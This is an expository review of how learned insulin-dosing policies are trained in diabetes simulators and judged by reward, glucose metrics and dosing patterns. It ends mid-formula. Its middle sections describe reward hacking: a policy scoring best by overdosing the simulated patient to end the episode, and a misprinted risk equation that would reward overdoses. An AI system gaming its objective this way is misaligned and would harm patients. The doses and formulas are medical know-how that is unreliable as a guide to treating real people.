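# Judging learned insulin-dosing policies by how they dose, not only by reward and glucose outcomes

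## Insulin dosing, automated delivery and policies learned in simulation

An insulin-dosing policy is a rule that maps a person's recent glucose readings and insulin doses to the next dose. Researchers can write such a rule by hand or train one, usually a neural network, by reinforcement learning. In training, a program doses simulated patients over years of simulated time and adjusts the rule towards dosing that earned a higher score. Researchers then judge the trained policy mostly by that score and by summaries of the patients' glucose, above all time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Neither measure necessarily takes the doses into account, so a policy can do well on both while giving insulin in a pattern that no clinician would prescribe. Recognising such a pattern takes some knowledge of how insulin works and how people normally dose it.

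### Type 1 diabetes and the delay in insulin

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose from the blood and limits how much the liver releases. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports an estimated 9.5 million people with the disease in 2025. They all depend on insulin delivered by injection or pump, and the amount they need changes with meals, sleep, exercise and stress.

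Too little insulin and too much insulin do harm on different timescales. *Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems to Automate Treatment in Type 1 Diabetes* (Hettiarachchi, 2023) lists blindness, amputation, kidney disease and cardiovascular disease among the effects of long exposure to high glucose (hyperglycaemia). Severe low glucose (hypoglycaemia) can cause loss of consciousness, seizures or death, and it can follow within hours of a single excessive dose. High glucose also becomes an emergency, ketoacidosis, when insulin runs out altogether, but for someone deciding on the next dose, too much insulin is usually the more immediate danger.

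Clinicians divide insulin dosing into basal and bolus. Basal insulin is the low background supply that holds glucose steady overnight and between meals. A bolus is a larger single dose that a person takes to cover a meal or bring down a high glucose reading.

The pump and the glucose sensor both introduce delays. A pump puts insulin under the skin, and the insulin must reach the blood before it can act. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) models this as two depots under the skin that drain into the plasma, followed by a further lag before the insulin affects the tissues. Rapid-acting insulin typically takes an hour or so to approach its peak effect and keeps working for several hours. The sensor adds another lag because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells, not in the blood. A dose computed from the current reading is therefore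 based on slightly old information and has most of its effect after conditions have changed. If the dose proves too large, the pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what it has already delivered.

### The standard bolus formula

People with diabetes, and the calculators built into their pumps, commonly work out a bolus like this:

bolus = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

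The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how far one unit should eventually lower glucose, in mg/dL. Insulin on board is the insulin from earlier doses that has not yet acted. A pump estimates it from the time and size of those doses.

Suppose a person about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate needs 1 unit of insulin per 10 g. Their glucose is 200 mg/dL, their target is 120 mg/dL, and each unit lowers their glucose by about 40 mg/dL. They also have 1 unit still active from an earlier dose. Covering the meal takes 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units, and correcting the high glucose takes (200 − 120) ÷ 40 = 2 units. Subtracting the active unit gives a dose of 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units.

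That last subtraction guards against a common mistake called insulin stacking, which is taking another correction while an earlier one is still working. Suppose the same person, with no meal coming and no insulin on board, takes the 2-unit correction at a glucose of 200 mg/dL. Half an hour later the reading has barely moved, because the insulin has barely begun to act. If the person then took a second 2-unit correction, the two doses together would, by the formula, lower glucose by 160 mg/dL, to 40.

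The carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor differ a great deal between people, so a dose in units means little without knowing who receives it. For the virtual patients in their simulator, Dalla Man and colleagues find the ratio by trial. Each patient receives a 50 g meal, and the right bolus keeps glucose above 90 mg/dL, lets it peak 40 to 80 mg/dL above its starting level and returns it to between 85 and 110 percent of that level after three hours. They set the correction factor by a clinical rule of thumb, 1,700 divided by the total daily insulin in units. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, took slightly different rules from a clinical consultation, dividing 500 by daily insulin for the ratio and 1,800 by daily insulin for the correction factor. One of their virtual adults, on about 50 units a day, has a ratio of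 9.9 g per unit, and a virtual nine-year-old on 17.5 units a day has a ratio of 28.6 g per unit. A 60 g meal therefore needs about 6 units in the adult and about 2 in the child. If the child received the adult's dose, it would be nearly 4 units too much, and each extra unit would lower the child's glucose by about 103 mg/dL.

Some studies that compare a policy with "the standard formula" use only part of it. The version that Fox and colleagues built to represent good human dosing has no term for insulin on board. Instead, it omits the correction part of a meal bolus if the patient has eaten in the previous three hours, which is a cruder way to avoid giving a correction while earlier insulin is still acting.

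### Automated insulin delivery

In an automated insulin delivery (AID) system, also known as an artificial pancreas, an algorithm sets an insulin pump's doses using readings from a continuous glucose sensor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. Hettiarachchi describes two families of algorithm in use. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds three weighted terms: how far glucose is from the target, the total of those deviations over time, and how fast glucose is changing. A model predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose under various dosing plans. It picks the plan with the best forecast, gives only the first dose, and repeats the process at the next reading.

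A PID controller responds to glucose changes after they happen, so it responds late to meals. As Fox and colleagues point out, it can also deliver too much insulin and cause hypoglycemia unless its designers add safety modifications. A model predictive controller uses predicted glucose to choose doses, but it can't anticipate a meal that hasn't been announced. Commercial systems mostly rely on the user to announce meals. In a hybrid closed loop, the algorithm adjusts basal insulin automatically, while the user estimates the carbohydrate in each meal and enters it, typically 20 minutes before eating.

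Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, report that most current commercial products are still hybrids, which rely on users to announce meals, and that people often misjudge carbohydrate or forget to enter it. Their review covers 69 studies of algorithms that try to work without meal announcements. Across these, the median precision of meal detection was 93 percent, so roughly 7 in every 100 detections were false, and detection took 25 to 40 minutes. If an algorithm gives a bolus after a false detection, the person receives insulin with no food to match it. Late detection is also a problem. In one of the reviewed studies, where detection took 40 minutes, the fully automated system achieved less time in range than a hybrid with announced meals.

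### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-designed rule with one that a program finds by trial and error. The state is the information the policy receives at each step, the action is the dose it returns, and the reward is a number that scores the step. Fox and colleagues use five-minute steps, the interval at which many sensors report. Their state holds the last four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses, 48 of each, and the action is a dose of zero units or more. The reward is the negative of the Magni risk function, which scores a glucose of 70 mg/dL as badly as one of 280. After each dose, the simulator moves the patient forward five minutes and produces a new reading, repeating this 288 times a day.

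Training searches for the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, which Fox and colleagues set at 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. With five-minute steps, a reward a little under six hours away counts half as much as an immediate one, so rewards still count well after a single dose has stopped working.

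Nobody in this set-up announces meals, and the policy has no access to the 13 quantities that make up the simulated patient's true condition, so it has to respond to a meal from the glucose rise alone. The limits on its doses matter just as much. Fox and colleagues scaled the action range so that the largest dose in one five-minute step roughly equals a normal meal bolus for that patient, and they mapped half of the network's output range to no insulin. When they removed that mapping for one virtual child, the share of ten-day test runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, their definition of catastrophic failure, rose from zero to 6.6 percent. Even with the mapping in place, the policy can give a meal-sized dose at three in the morning, or two of them ten minutes apart, and only the reward discourages it from doing so.

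Other groups set these limits differently. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) uses three-minute steps and allows boluses of 0 to 3 units in increments of 0.2, with a short refractory period that blocks rapid re-dosing. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), the policy sets the basal rate, and its input includes the time of day and any carbohydrate eaten since the last observation. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that direct, continuous control of basal insulin is unlike ordinary care, where clinicians prescribe basal rates and rarely change them. In its simulator, the program recommends boluses and meals to a patient who may not comply. These choices determine which kinds of bad dosing are possible.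 The refractory period prevents the fastest stacking whatever the policy has learned, and a policy that controls only the basal rate can respond to a meal only by changing that rate.

Training these policies on people would be too slow and too dangerous. Fox and colleagues needed 16.5 years of data for each patient to train a policy from scratch, and over two years when they started from a policy trained on someone else. When they trained from scratch, every version of the policy from the first 50 of the 300 training rounds had a catastrophic failure rate above 17 percent.

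### The simulator and what it leaves out

Most of this training takes place in the UVA/Padova simulator, developed at the Universities of Virginia and Padova, or in a copy of it. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the original simulator, which uses a set of equations to model how a meal passes through the stomach and gut, how glucose moves between blood and tissue, and how insulin travels from skin to plasma. The model has 26 free parameters, and each virtual patient is one set of values for them. The full population has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Additional models simulate sensor errors and the stepwise delivery of insulin pumps. In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing. Three months later it allowed a human trial of a closed-loop algorithm based on simulation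 alone.

Academic work on reinforcement learning often uses an open version of the simulator. Xie released simglucose, a Python implementation of the 2008 simulator for research use only (*A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*, 2018). It has 30 virtual patients: 10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults. According to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*, the distributed version of the original simulator has the same number of patients in each group by default.

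Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator for single-meal scenarios only. They add that it can simulate several meals, but that the results would not be realistic because the simulated patients' parameters never change. Papers still tend to cite the FDA's acceptance as evidence that the simulator is realistic. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, which combines deep reinforcement learning with model predictive control and tests the result in simglucose, cites the acceptance to support the simulator's clinical relevance. Fox and colleagues tested their policies on ten-day runs with up to six meals a day, which goes beyond the single-meal scenarios the FDA accepted.

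Fixed parameters remove much of what makes dosing hard. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the UVA/Padova simulator, the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, and there is no dawn phenomenon, the early-morning rise in glucose that many people with diabetes have to dose for. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues, 2018) added insulin sensitivity that varies over the day, but simglucose copies the 2008 version. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the UVA/Padova simulator does not model physical activity either.

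The simulator's handling of low glucose is a more serious problem for learning a dosing policy. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report that closed-loop trials in people showed hypoglycaemia much more often than the 2008 simulator predicted. The 2013 version therefore makes insulin act more strongly when glucose is low and adds glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose by making the liver release it. A policy trained on the 2008 version is probably penalised too little for aggressive dosing, because an overdose that would cause hypoglycaemia in a person may leave the virtual patient's glucose just within range.

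The simulated patients in Fox and colleagues' set-up also don't eat to treat a low, so their lows run deeper than many real ones would. Real people drink juice or take glucose tablets, which is why Fox and colleagues call their catastrophic failures serious but manageable. But rescue eating can also hide a fault in the dosing. Someone may have an acceptable glucose trace only because they eat sugar every afternoon to keep up with a policy's doses.

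Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that simulation serves to test extreme situations and rule out bad algorithms, but that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people.

### Reward, glucose trace and doses

An evaluator of a learned policy can look at the reward it collected, the glucose trace that resulted, or the doses it gave. The reward depends only on what its designer put into the formula, which in Fox and colleagues' set-up is glucose alone. The trace depends on the doses, the meals and the patient's body. Kovatchev and colleagues gave three virtual patients the same 75 g of carbohydrate and the same 5-unit bolus and got three different glucose curves. Different doses can also leave similar traces, because the insulin depots under the skin smooth out differences in timing. An evaluator might therefore need the dose record to distinguish one 6-unit bolus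 from six 1-unit doses spread over half an hour, since their traces can be rather similar.

Fox and colleagues report reward, glucose outcomes and dosing for a PID controller and a learned policy, both working without meal announcements. Median risk, the quantity behind the reward, was 6.50 for the learned policy and 8.86 for the PID controller, an improvement of about a quarter. Median time in range hardly differed, at 72.7 percent for the learned policy and 71.7 percent for the PID controller, but the dosing clearly did. The learned policy gave most of its post-meal insulin within an hour of the meal, while the PID controller took more than 90 minutes. The learned policy also gave 54.7 percent of the day's insulin in the hour after meals, compared with 48.5 percent for the standard formula, even though the formula received an announcement of every meal.

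Fox and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy infers meals quickly, which is a fair reading. A clinician would also want to know how much insulin the policy gives when glucose rises for some reason other than a meal. An average over the hours after meals doesn't show this, and neither do the risk score and the time in range.

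## What cumulative reward measures and where it misleads

Training adjusts a policy to raise its cumulative reward, so researchers tend to look at the reward first when judging the policy. But the reward also depends on the reward formula, the discount factor, the episode length and the simulated meals. Changing any of these changes the reward even if the policy would still give the same dose in every situation.

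With Fox and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, a policy that earns the same reward r at every five-minute step forever has a cumulative reward of r ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100r.

### The Magni risk function

In 2007 Magni and co-workers proposed the risk function that Fox and colleagues turn into a reward by changing its sign:

risk(b) = 10 × [c₀ × ((ln b)^c₁ − c₂)]²

Here b is glucose in mg/dL, and the constants are c₀ = 3.35506, c₁ = 0.8353 and c₂ = 3.7932. The logarithm compresses the high end of the scale, and subtracting c₂ puts the zero at about 139 mg/dL. Squaring makes the risk grow faster the further glucose moves from that point. The risk is about 3 at 180 mg/dL, 16 at 250 and 22 at 280. It is also about 22 at 70 mg/dL, and rises to 43 at 54. Fox and colleagues give 25 for both 70 and 280, slightly more than their constants produce.

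The equation printed in the paper has a misplaced bracket, so it multiplies only the logarithm term by c₀ and subtracts c₂ afterwards. As printed, it gives a risk of zero at about 3 mg/dL, rising to about 550 at 70 mg/dL and 1,090 at 280, so a dying patient would score best. The error must be only in the printed equation, not in the reward used for training, because an average risk of 6.5, roughly what the learned policy achieved, would otherwise require glucose below 5 mg/dL. But anyone who rebuilt the reward from the printed equation would train a policy to overdose people.

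### When every reward is negative

The Magni risk is never negative, so the reward is never positive, and each further step of the patient's life either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. In Fox and colleagues' set-up, an episode ends when glucose drops below 10 mg/dL or exceeds 1,000, which stops the negative rewards. They point out that a policy can then maximise its score by killing the patient as quickly as possible to end the episode.

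Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy leaves the patient at 250 mg/dL indefinitely. The risk is 15.7 at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted total risk is about 1,570. A second policy gives a massive overdose, and the risk averages 100 for 12 steps, or one hour, before the episode ends. Its total is 100 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹¹), or about 1,136, so the policy that kills the patient gets the better score. A real overdose under the skin would take longer than an hour to do this, but glucose would also pass through the healthy range on the way down, where each step adds almost no risk.

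The overdose earns a higher cumulative reward only when the alternative is poor control. Its total penalty equals that of surviving indefinitely at an average risk of 11.4, whereas a policy that held the average at 6.5 would have a penalty of only 650. Untrained policies usually do far worse than that, so the perverse incentive is probably strongest early in training, before the policy has found a decent way of dosing.

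Fox and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting 100,000 from the reward whenever an episode ended in dangerous glucose. In the illustration, the overdose would then lower the total by around 90,000. On a subset of six patients, the penalty cut the share of ten-day runs with a catastrophic failure from 4.2 percent to 0.2 percent. The discount also shrinks the penalty, so a death a full day away subtracts only about 5,500 from the current total. This may be one reason they tuned the discount factor and the penalty together.

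When they adapted an already trained policy to a new patient, they instead dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward. A step then earns a positive reward as long as the risk is below 100, which by the formula means glucose between roughly 33 and 620 mg/dL, so surviving longer raises the total. If every episode had the same length, adding a constant would not change which policy came out best, but here a policy can cut an episode short. The constant also shows that the size of a cumulative reward means little, since identical dosing with a steady risk of 6.5 yields −650 under the first reward and +9,350 under the second.

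### Reward, glucose and failures in the 2020 study

Fox and colleagues' scores are now dated, but few studies report reward, glucose outcomes and failures together as fully. They trained a separate policy for each of 30 virtual patients with an algorithm called soft actor-critic. One network, the actor, picks doses, and another, the critic, estimates the cumulative reward that will follow each dose. Training moves the actor towards doses with higher estimates, with a bonus for varying the doses to help the policy explore. For testing, they removed the random variation and reported the undiscounted average risk over each ten-day run. The reported number is therefore close to, but not the same as, the one that training maximised.

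Each method was tested on 100 ten-day runs per patient for each of three separate training runs, a total of 90,000 simulated days. The comparison methods were credible, since the PID controller was tuned for each patient to minimise the same risk function. The table gives medians, except in the last column, which gives the share of all runs that ended in catastrophic failure.

| Method in Fox and colleagues | Meals announced? | Risk | % of time 70–180 mg/dL | % below 70 | % above 180 | % of runs failing |
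|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | No | 8.86 | 71.7 | 2.0 | 24.7 | 0.12 |
| Policy trained from scratch | No | 6.50 | 72.7 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 0.07 |
| Policy transferred from another patient | No | 6.83 | 71.9 | 1.0 | 26.6 | 0.22 |
| Standard formula | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1 | 2.6 | 23.9 | 0.26 |
| PID controller with formula boluses for meals | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5 | 3.2 | 18.7 | 0.00 |
| Learned policy with formula boluses for meals | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 0.00 |
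| Learned policy that sees the simulator's full state | Not needed | 3.58 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 0.01 |

The paper's abstract reports that reinforcement learning cut median risk by nearly 50 percent, from 8.34 to 4.24. Those figures compare the standard formula with the learned policy that receives formula boluses for announced meals. Without announcements, the learned policy improved on the PID controller by only about a quarter. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, published in January 2026, conflates the two results by citing the 50 percent reduction and adding that the method did not require patients to estimate carbohydrate.

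The ranking by risk also differs from the ranking by glucose outcomes. The policy trained from scratch has a lower risk than the PID controller with meal boluses, 6.50 against 8.31, although it kept glucose in range for less of the time and above 180 mg/dL for considerably longer. Fox and colleagues explain that the learned policies cause little hypoglycaemia, which the Magni function penalises heavily. Many clinicians would accept that trade-off, but the choice of risk function fixed it before any policy was trained. Very different glucose patterns can also produce similar average risks. By the same formula, a patient whose glucose stayed at 202 mg/dL all day and night would have an average risk of about 6.4, slightly better than the median for the policy trained from scratch, despite spending no time in range.

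The transferred policies show more clearly how the score can mislead. Before Fox and colleagues trained them further on the new patient, their median risk was 10.31 and no run failed. By the end of training, median risk had fallen by a third to 6.83, but there were 20 catastrophic failures. The failure rate was 0.5 percent after five rounds and 0.22 percent at the end, nearly twice the PID controller's rate. The researchers suggest that training on the individual patient may have taught the policies to dose too aggressively.

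The score also depends on how regularly the virtual patients eat. For one virtual adult, Fox and colleagues removed snacks, made every day's meals identical and varied only the regularity of mealtimes. Going from very irregular to almost fixed mealtimes lowered the learned policy's median risk from 8.33 to 6.36, and the PID controller's from 9.66 to 8.53. A study with regular mealtimes can therefore report better scores than one with irregular mealtimes, even if its policy is no better.

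### Choosing a policy by its score

Training produces a policy after each round, and some later policies are much worse than the ones before them, so researchers have to choose which to keep. Fox and colleagues ran every candidate for ten days on validation data (meals and sensor noise that they didn't use for training or the final test) and compared three ways of choosing.

Keeping the policy from the final round of training, the usual practice in reinforcement learning, led to catastrophic failure in almost half of the test runs. Picking the policy with the lowest validation risk still led to failure in nearly a fifth. Discarding every policy that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL during validation, then picking the lowest-risk policy from the rest, reduced the failure rate to 0.07 percent.

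The second result is more troubling because picking the best score seems reasonable. Averaging over a long run helps explain it. A ten-day run has 2,880 steps, so an hour at 25 mg/dL, where the Magni risk is about 146, adds only 0.6 to the average. That is roughly a quarter of the gap between the PID controller and the policy trained from scratch, and a policy can easily make it up with slightly better control during the rest of the run. The minimum-glucose filter uses only the lowest glucose value, so good control elsewhere can't compensate for a severe low.

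Rare failures are easy to miss. Fox and colleagues counted 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 ten-day test runs of the transferred policies, but none in the runs that used the first five test seeds (a seed fixes the random meals and sensor noise of a run), even though those runs cover more than 12 years of simulated time. Five seeds, 30 patients and three training runs give 450 test runs, in which a failure rate of 0.22 percent would produce one failure on average. If the runs were independent, the chance of seeing none would be over a third. Ruling out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence would take about 1,350 runs without a failure.

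They also report only 5 failures in three-day runs and conclude that longer runs fail more often. Most of that difference is probably due to the shorter simulated time, since at a constant failure rate, three tenths of the time would produce about 6 failures instead of 20.

Two further measures reduced failures. Giving the simulator a new random seed at each restart during training lowered the failure rate on seven difficult patients from 2.05 to 0.15 percent, although one patient, adult 9, accounted for much of the change. For the policies trained from scratch, keeping the best of three training runs lowered the failure rate from 0.07 percent to zero. Fox and colleagues caution that tests of this kind can miss failures.

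### Nine rewards for the same patient

Researchers choose the reward formula, so one check is to vary it and hold everything else fixed. *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* does this with nine rewards. It uses one virtual patient from a different simulator, the Hovorka model, and one learning algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy. The patient eats four meals a day and takes a bolus calculated by formula for each, with errors of up to 30 percent in the carbohydrate count. The experiment uses carbohydrate ratios of 30 g per unit and 25 g per unit; the second gives more insulin for the same meal. The tests cover 100 episodes of 36 hours.

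Five of the rewards are symmetric, meaning they treat a reading above the target the same as one equally far below it, or any reading above the range the same as any reading below it. Four are asymmetric and penalise low readings more than high ones. The table shows some of the rewards, with the range set at 72 to 180 mg/dL.

| Reward | % in range (30 g/unit) | % low | % in range (25 g/unit) | % low |
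|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from 108 mg/dL | 89.8 | 4.1 | 92.8 | 2.5 |
| 1 if in range, otherwise 0 | 86.9 | 6.7 | 92.0 | 4.9 |
| Clinical risk index | 86.6 | 3.8 | 91.5 | 1.6 |
| Piecewise, −100 below 54 mg/dL, zero above 180 | 88.1 | 0.5 | 87.8 | 0.1 |
| Squared distance from a path back to target | 89.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 | 0.1 |
| No learned policy, formula dosing only | 83.5 | 2.4 | 79.2 | 14.7 |

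The squared reward achieved the most time in range at both ratios, but it also produced more hypoglycaemia than any of the four asymmetric rewards, because its penalty depends only on a reading's distance from the target, not its direction. A reading of 54 mg/dL, which counts as severe hypoglycaemia in this experiment, is 54 below the target, so it receives the same penalty as 162, an acceptable reading 54 above the target. A reading of 180 receives a larger penalty than either.

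The reward that gives 1 for each step in range and 0 otherwise trains the policy directly on time in range. It didn't produce the most time in range at either ratio, and at 30 g per unit the patient spent longer with low glucose than under any other reward. A likely reason is that the reward doesn't depend on how far outside the range a reading is, so 71 mg/dL and 40 mg/dL score the same.

The clinical risk index penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose, but at 30 g per unit the policy trained on it spent more time low than formula dosing did. A heavier penalty on lows evidently does not guarantee less time low. The best compromise came from a reward with a moving target, which compares glucose with a path that falls gradually from a high reading and rises quickly from a low one. The policy trained on this reward nearly eliminated hypoglycaemia and kept time in range close to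 that achieved with the squared reward.

*Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* reports how much results varied across test episodes, but not across repeated training runs, and policies trained on the same reward can differ a good deal. Gaps of one or two percentage points in time in range may therefore mean little. The difference in hypoglycaemia, 4 percent versus almost none, is harder to attribute to chance. The policies had to be compared on glucose outcomes because each was trained on a different reward, which made their cumulative rewards incomparable.

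### Trading lows against highs in one number

Each of these formulas weighs low glucose against high glucose, but the weighting is seldom stated openly. For four rewards, the table gives the high reading that scores as badly as a given low one. One of these rewards, from *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), squares the distance from 108 mg/dL and doubles the penalty for readings below that level.

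| Reward | High reading scored like 70 mg/dL | High reading scored like 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from 108 mg/dL | 146 | 162 |
| Thomas and colleagues' reward | 162 | 185 |
| Clinical risk index | 180 | 232 |
| Magni risk | 280 | 368 |

A policy trained on the second reward could accept an hour at 54 mg/dL to avoid slightly more than an hour at 185. Under the Magni risk, the same trade would require avoiding an hour at 368. All four reward formulas look sensible, and the researchers who chose them meant to discourage hypoglycaemia.

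Thomas and colleagues argue that the difficulty is built into the usual method of discouraging a bad outcome, which is to subtract a weighted penalty from the main objective. If the weight is too small, the penalty has almost no effect, and if it is too large, the penalty overwhelms the main objective. The right value depends on facts about the patient that nobody knows beforehand. They demonstrate this on a simpler problem, predicting job applicants' aptitude without favouring one group. Halving the correct weight left far more bias than intended, and doubling it made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. The weight also has no natural unit, so a doctor has no basis for choosing 2 over 5. Even a well-chosen weight can fail when data are scarce, because a policy may show few glucose lows in the recorded days by luck.

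### Low glucose as a separate constraint

Their alternative takes low glucose out of the reward's balancing act and makes it a condition that the learning algorithm has to meet:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the recorded data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it returns. g measures how much more low glucose that policy causes than the current treatment, so g ≤ 0 means no increase. The constraint is that the probability of the algorithm returning a policy that makes lows worse must be at most δ, which Thomas and colleagues set at 5 percent. δ is above zero because no amount of past data can completely rule out bad luck. Among the policies that pass, the algorithm can still optimize for reward.

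The algorithm was tested on the two settings in the standard bolus formula, using one virtual adult in a newer version of the UVA/Padova simulator. The test assumes that a doctor has proposed a carbohydrate ratio between 8.5 and 11 g per unit and a correction factor between 10 and 15 mg/dL per unit. Each day, the patient uses a random pair of values from these ranges. The algorithm then evaluates 27 narrower ranges. For each one, it reweights the recorded days to estimate how much low glucose the range would cause, and calculates a cautious bound on that estimate. It discards any range whose bound is not better than the level under the current treatment, then returns the remaining range with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it returns "No Solution Found" and keeps the doctor's settings.

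Thomas and colleagues also ran the same procedure without the constraint. It always changed the settings, and with little data it often increased low glucose, even though its reward counted lows double. The unconstrained version needed about 75 days of data to avoid this in at least 95 percent of trials. The constrained version did not increase low glucose in any of the 200 trials. It began to return new settings frequently after 100 to 150 days of data and almost always did so after 180. The guarantee therefore meant waiting an extra month or two, and its benefit came mainly in the early months.

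Thomas and colleagues seem right that the doctor's range had not already made the problem safe. They note that it included dangerous values, since a ratio near 8.5 caused frequent hypoglycaemia in this patient, and that the unconstrained version did harm inside the same range. The study still has serious limits. The guarantee is approximate because it relies on a t-test that assumes roughly normal averages, and the result comes from a single virtual patient. Choosing among 27 ranges for two numbers is also far easier than checking a neural network that picks a dose every five minutes.

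The constraint also trades off glucose readings of different severity. In this experiment, it measures low glucose using the low half of the reward, which starts to count at 108 mg/dL. A harmless reading of 90 therefore adds to the measure, and an hour at 54 mg/dL weighs about as much as nine hours at 90. A policy could cause more severe lows and still pass if it spent less time in the 90s. A stricter definition of low glucose would fix this, and the framework lets the user supply one. But, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, the framework doesn't protect against harm the user never thought to define. An odd dosing pattern that causes no extra lows would fully satisfy this constraint.

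### Ranking by cumulative reward in 2026

Some researchers still use cumulative reward to rank algorithms. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, one recent example, uses it at several points, alongside time in various glucose ranges. Each step of its one-day runs earns a reward between 0 and 1, but if glucose falls below 40 mg/dL, the run ends early with a penalty of −15. A day's total can therefore range from −15 to 288. Because nearly every step adds to the total, this reward does not favour an early death the way a purely negative one does.

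The researchers first compare three learning algorithms by their reward curves on one patient. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) did best on reward and also on glucose outcomes, with 76 percent of time in range against 55 percent for one of the other algorithms. They then use cumulative reward to compare three reward functions, which is harder to defend because a more generous formula raises the curve without improving the dosing. The comparison would be sound if they had rescored all three policies with a common reward, but they don't mention doing so.

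The main result is that a hybrid of PPO and model predictive control collected significantly more reward than PPO alone in both adults and children, with a smaller p-value in children (2 × 10⁻⁶). In adults, time in range was 72.5 percent for the hybrid, 70.0 percent for PPO, and 69.9 percent for the standard formula with announced meals. Time below range was 1.5 percent for the hybrid and 0.9 percent for the formula. In children, the formula produced better clinical outcomes than both learned methods, and the researchers concede that the hybrid failed to find an effective strategy. The statistical evidence for a gain in reward was therefore stronger in the group for which the researchers consider the policy inadequate. The test showed only that the hybrid outscored PPO, which had performed poorly in children.

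The hybrid also uses cumulative reward to select individual doses. Its predictive component simulates 30 possible dose sequences over six steps (30 minutes), discards those in which predicted glucose falls below 54 mg/dL, and selects the first dose of the sequence with the highest total reward. Rapid-acting insulin needs about an hour to approach its peak effect, so most of a dose's effect comes after the simulation ends, and an excessive dose can pass the safety check with a good score.

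## What time in range and other glucose metrics measure and leave out

Studies usually rank policies by both reward and summaries of the patients' glucose. These outcome metrics require only sensor readings, and their definitions don't depend on the reward used to train the policy. Clinicians also use them for patients whose insulin is not dosed by an algorithm.

### Definitions and consensus targets

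*Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019) gives the targets that an international panel of physicians, researchers and people with diabetes agreed on that year.

| Share of time | Glucose, mg/dL | Target for most adults | Target for older or high-risk adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| In range | 70–180 | above 70% | above 50% |
| Below range | under 70 | under 4% | under 1% |
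| Very low | under 54 | under 1% | none given |
| Above range | over 180 | under 25% | none given |
| Very high | over 250 | under 5% | under 10% |

Time below range includes the very low readings and time above range includes the very high ones, so the shares in, below and above range add up to 100 percent. The 4 percent limit allows just under an hour a day below 70 mg/dL. In pregnancy, the target range is 63 to 140 mg/dL. *Is It Time to Move Beyond TIR to TITR?* (Dunn, Ajjan and colleagues, 2024) examines a tighter range of 70 to 140 mg/dL for people with diabetes generally.

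The panel also advised clinicians to bring time below range within its limit before working on time in range or time above range. Ranking policies by time in range alone leaves out the priority given to reducing time below range.

Battelino and colleagues recommend 14 days of data with the sensor active at least 70 percent of the time. In type 1 diabetes, two weeks of data reflect a person's average glucose better than their lows, and the panel suggests that someone with unstable glucose may need about four weeks.

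The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how much glucose swings around its average. *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* defines it as:

CV = standard deviation ÷ mean glucose × 100%

The consensus target for the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, is 36 percent or less. A standard deviation of 50 mg/dL gives a CV of 33 percent if the mean is 150 mg/dL, but only 17 percent if the mean is 300, so a patient can have a low CV despite very poor glucose control. *Continuous glucose monitoring assessment of metabolic control in east African children* reports 13 young patients with a CV under 36 percent, nine of whom had constantly high glucose, with means between 315 and 418 mg/dL.

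The low and high blood glucose indices (LBGI and HBGI) take account of how far each reading strays. The usual formula first rescales a reading b, in mg/dL:

f(b) = 1.509 × [(ln b)^1.084 − 5.381]

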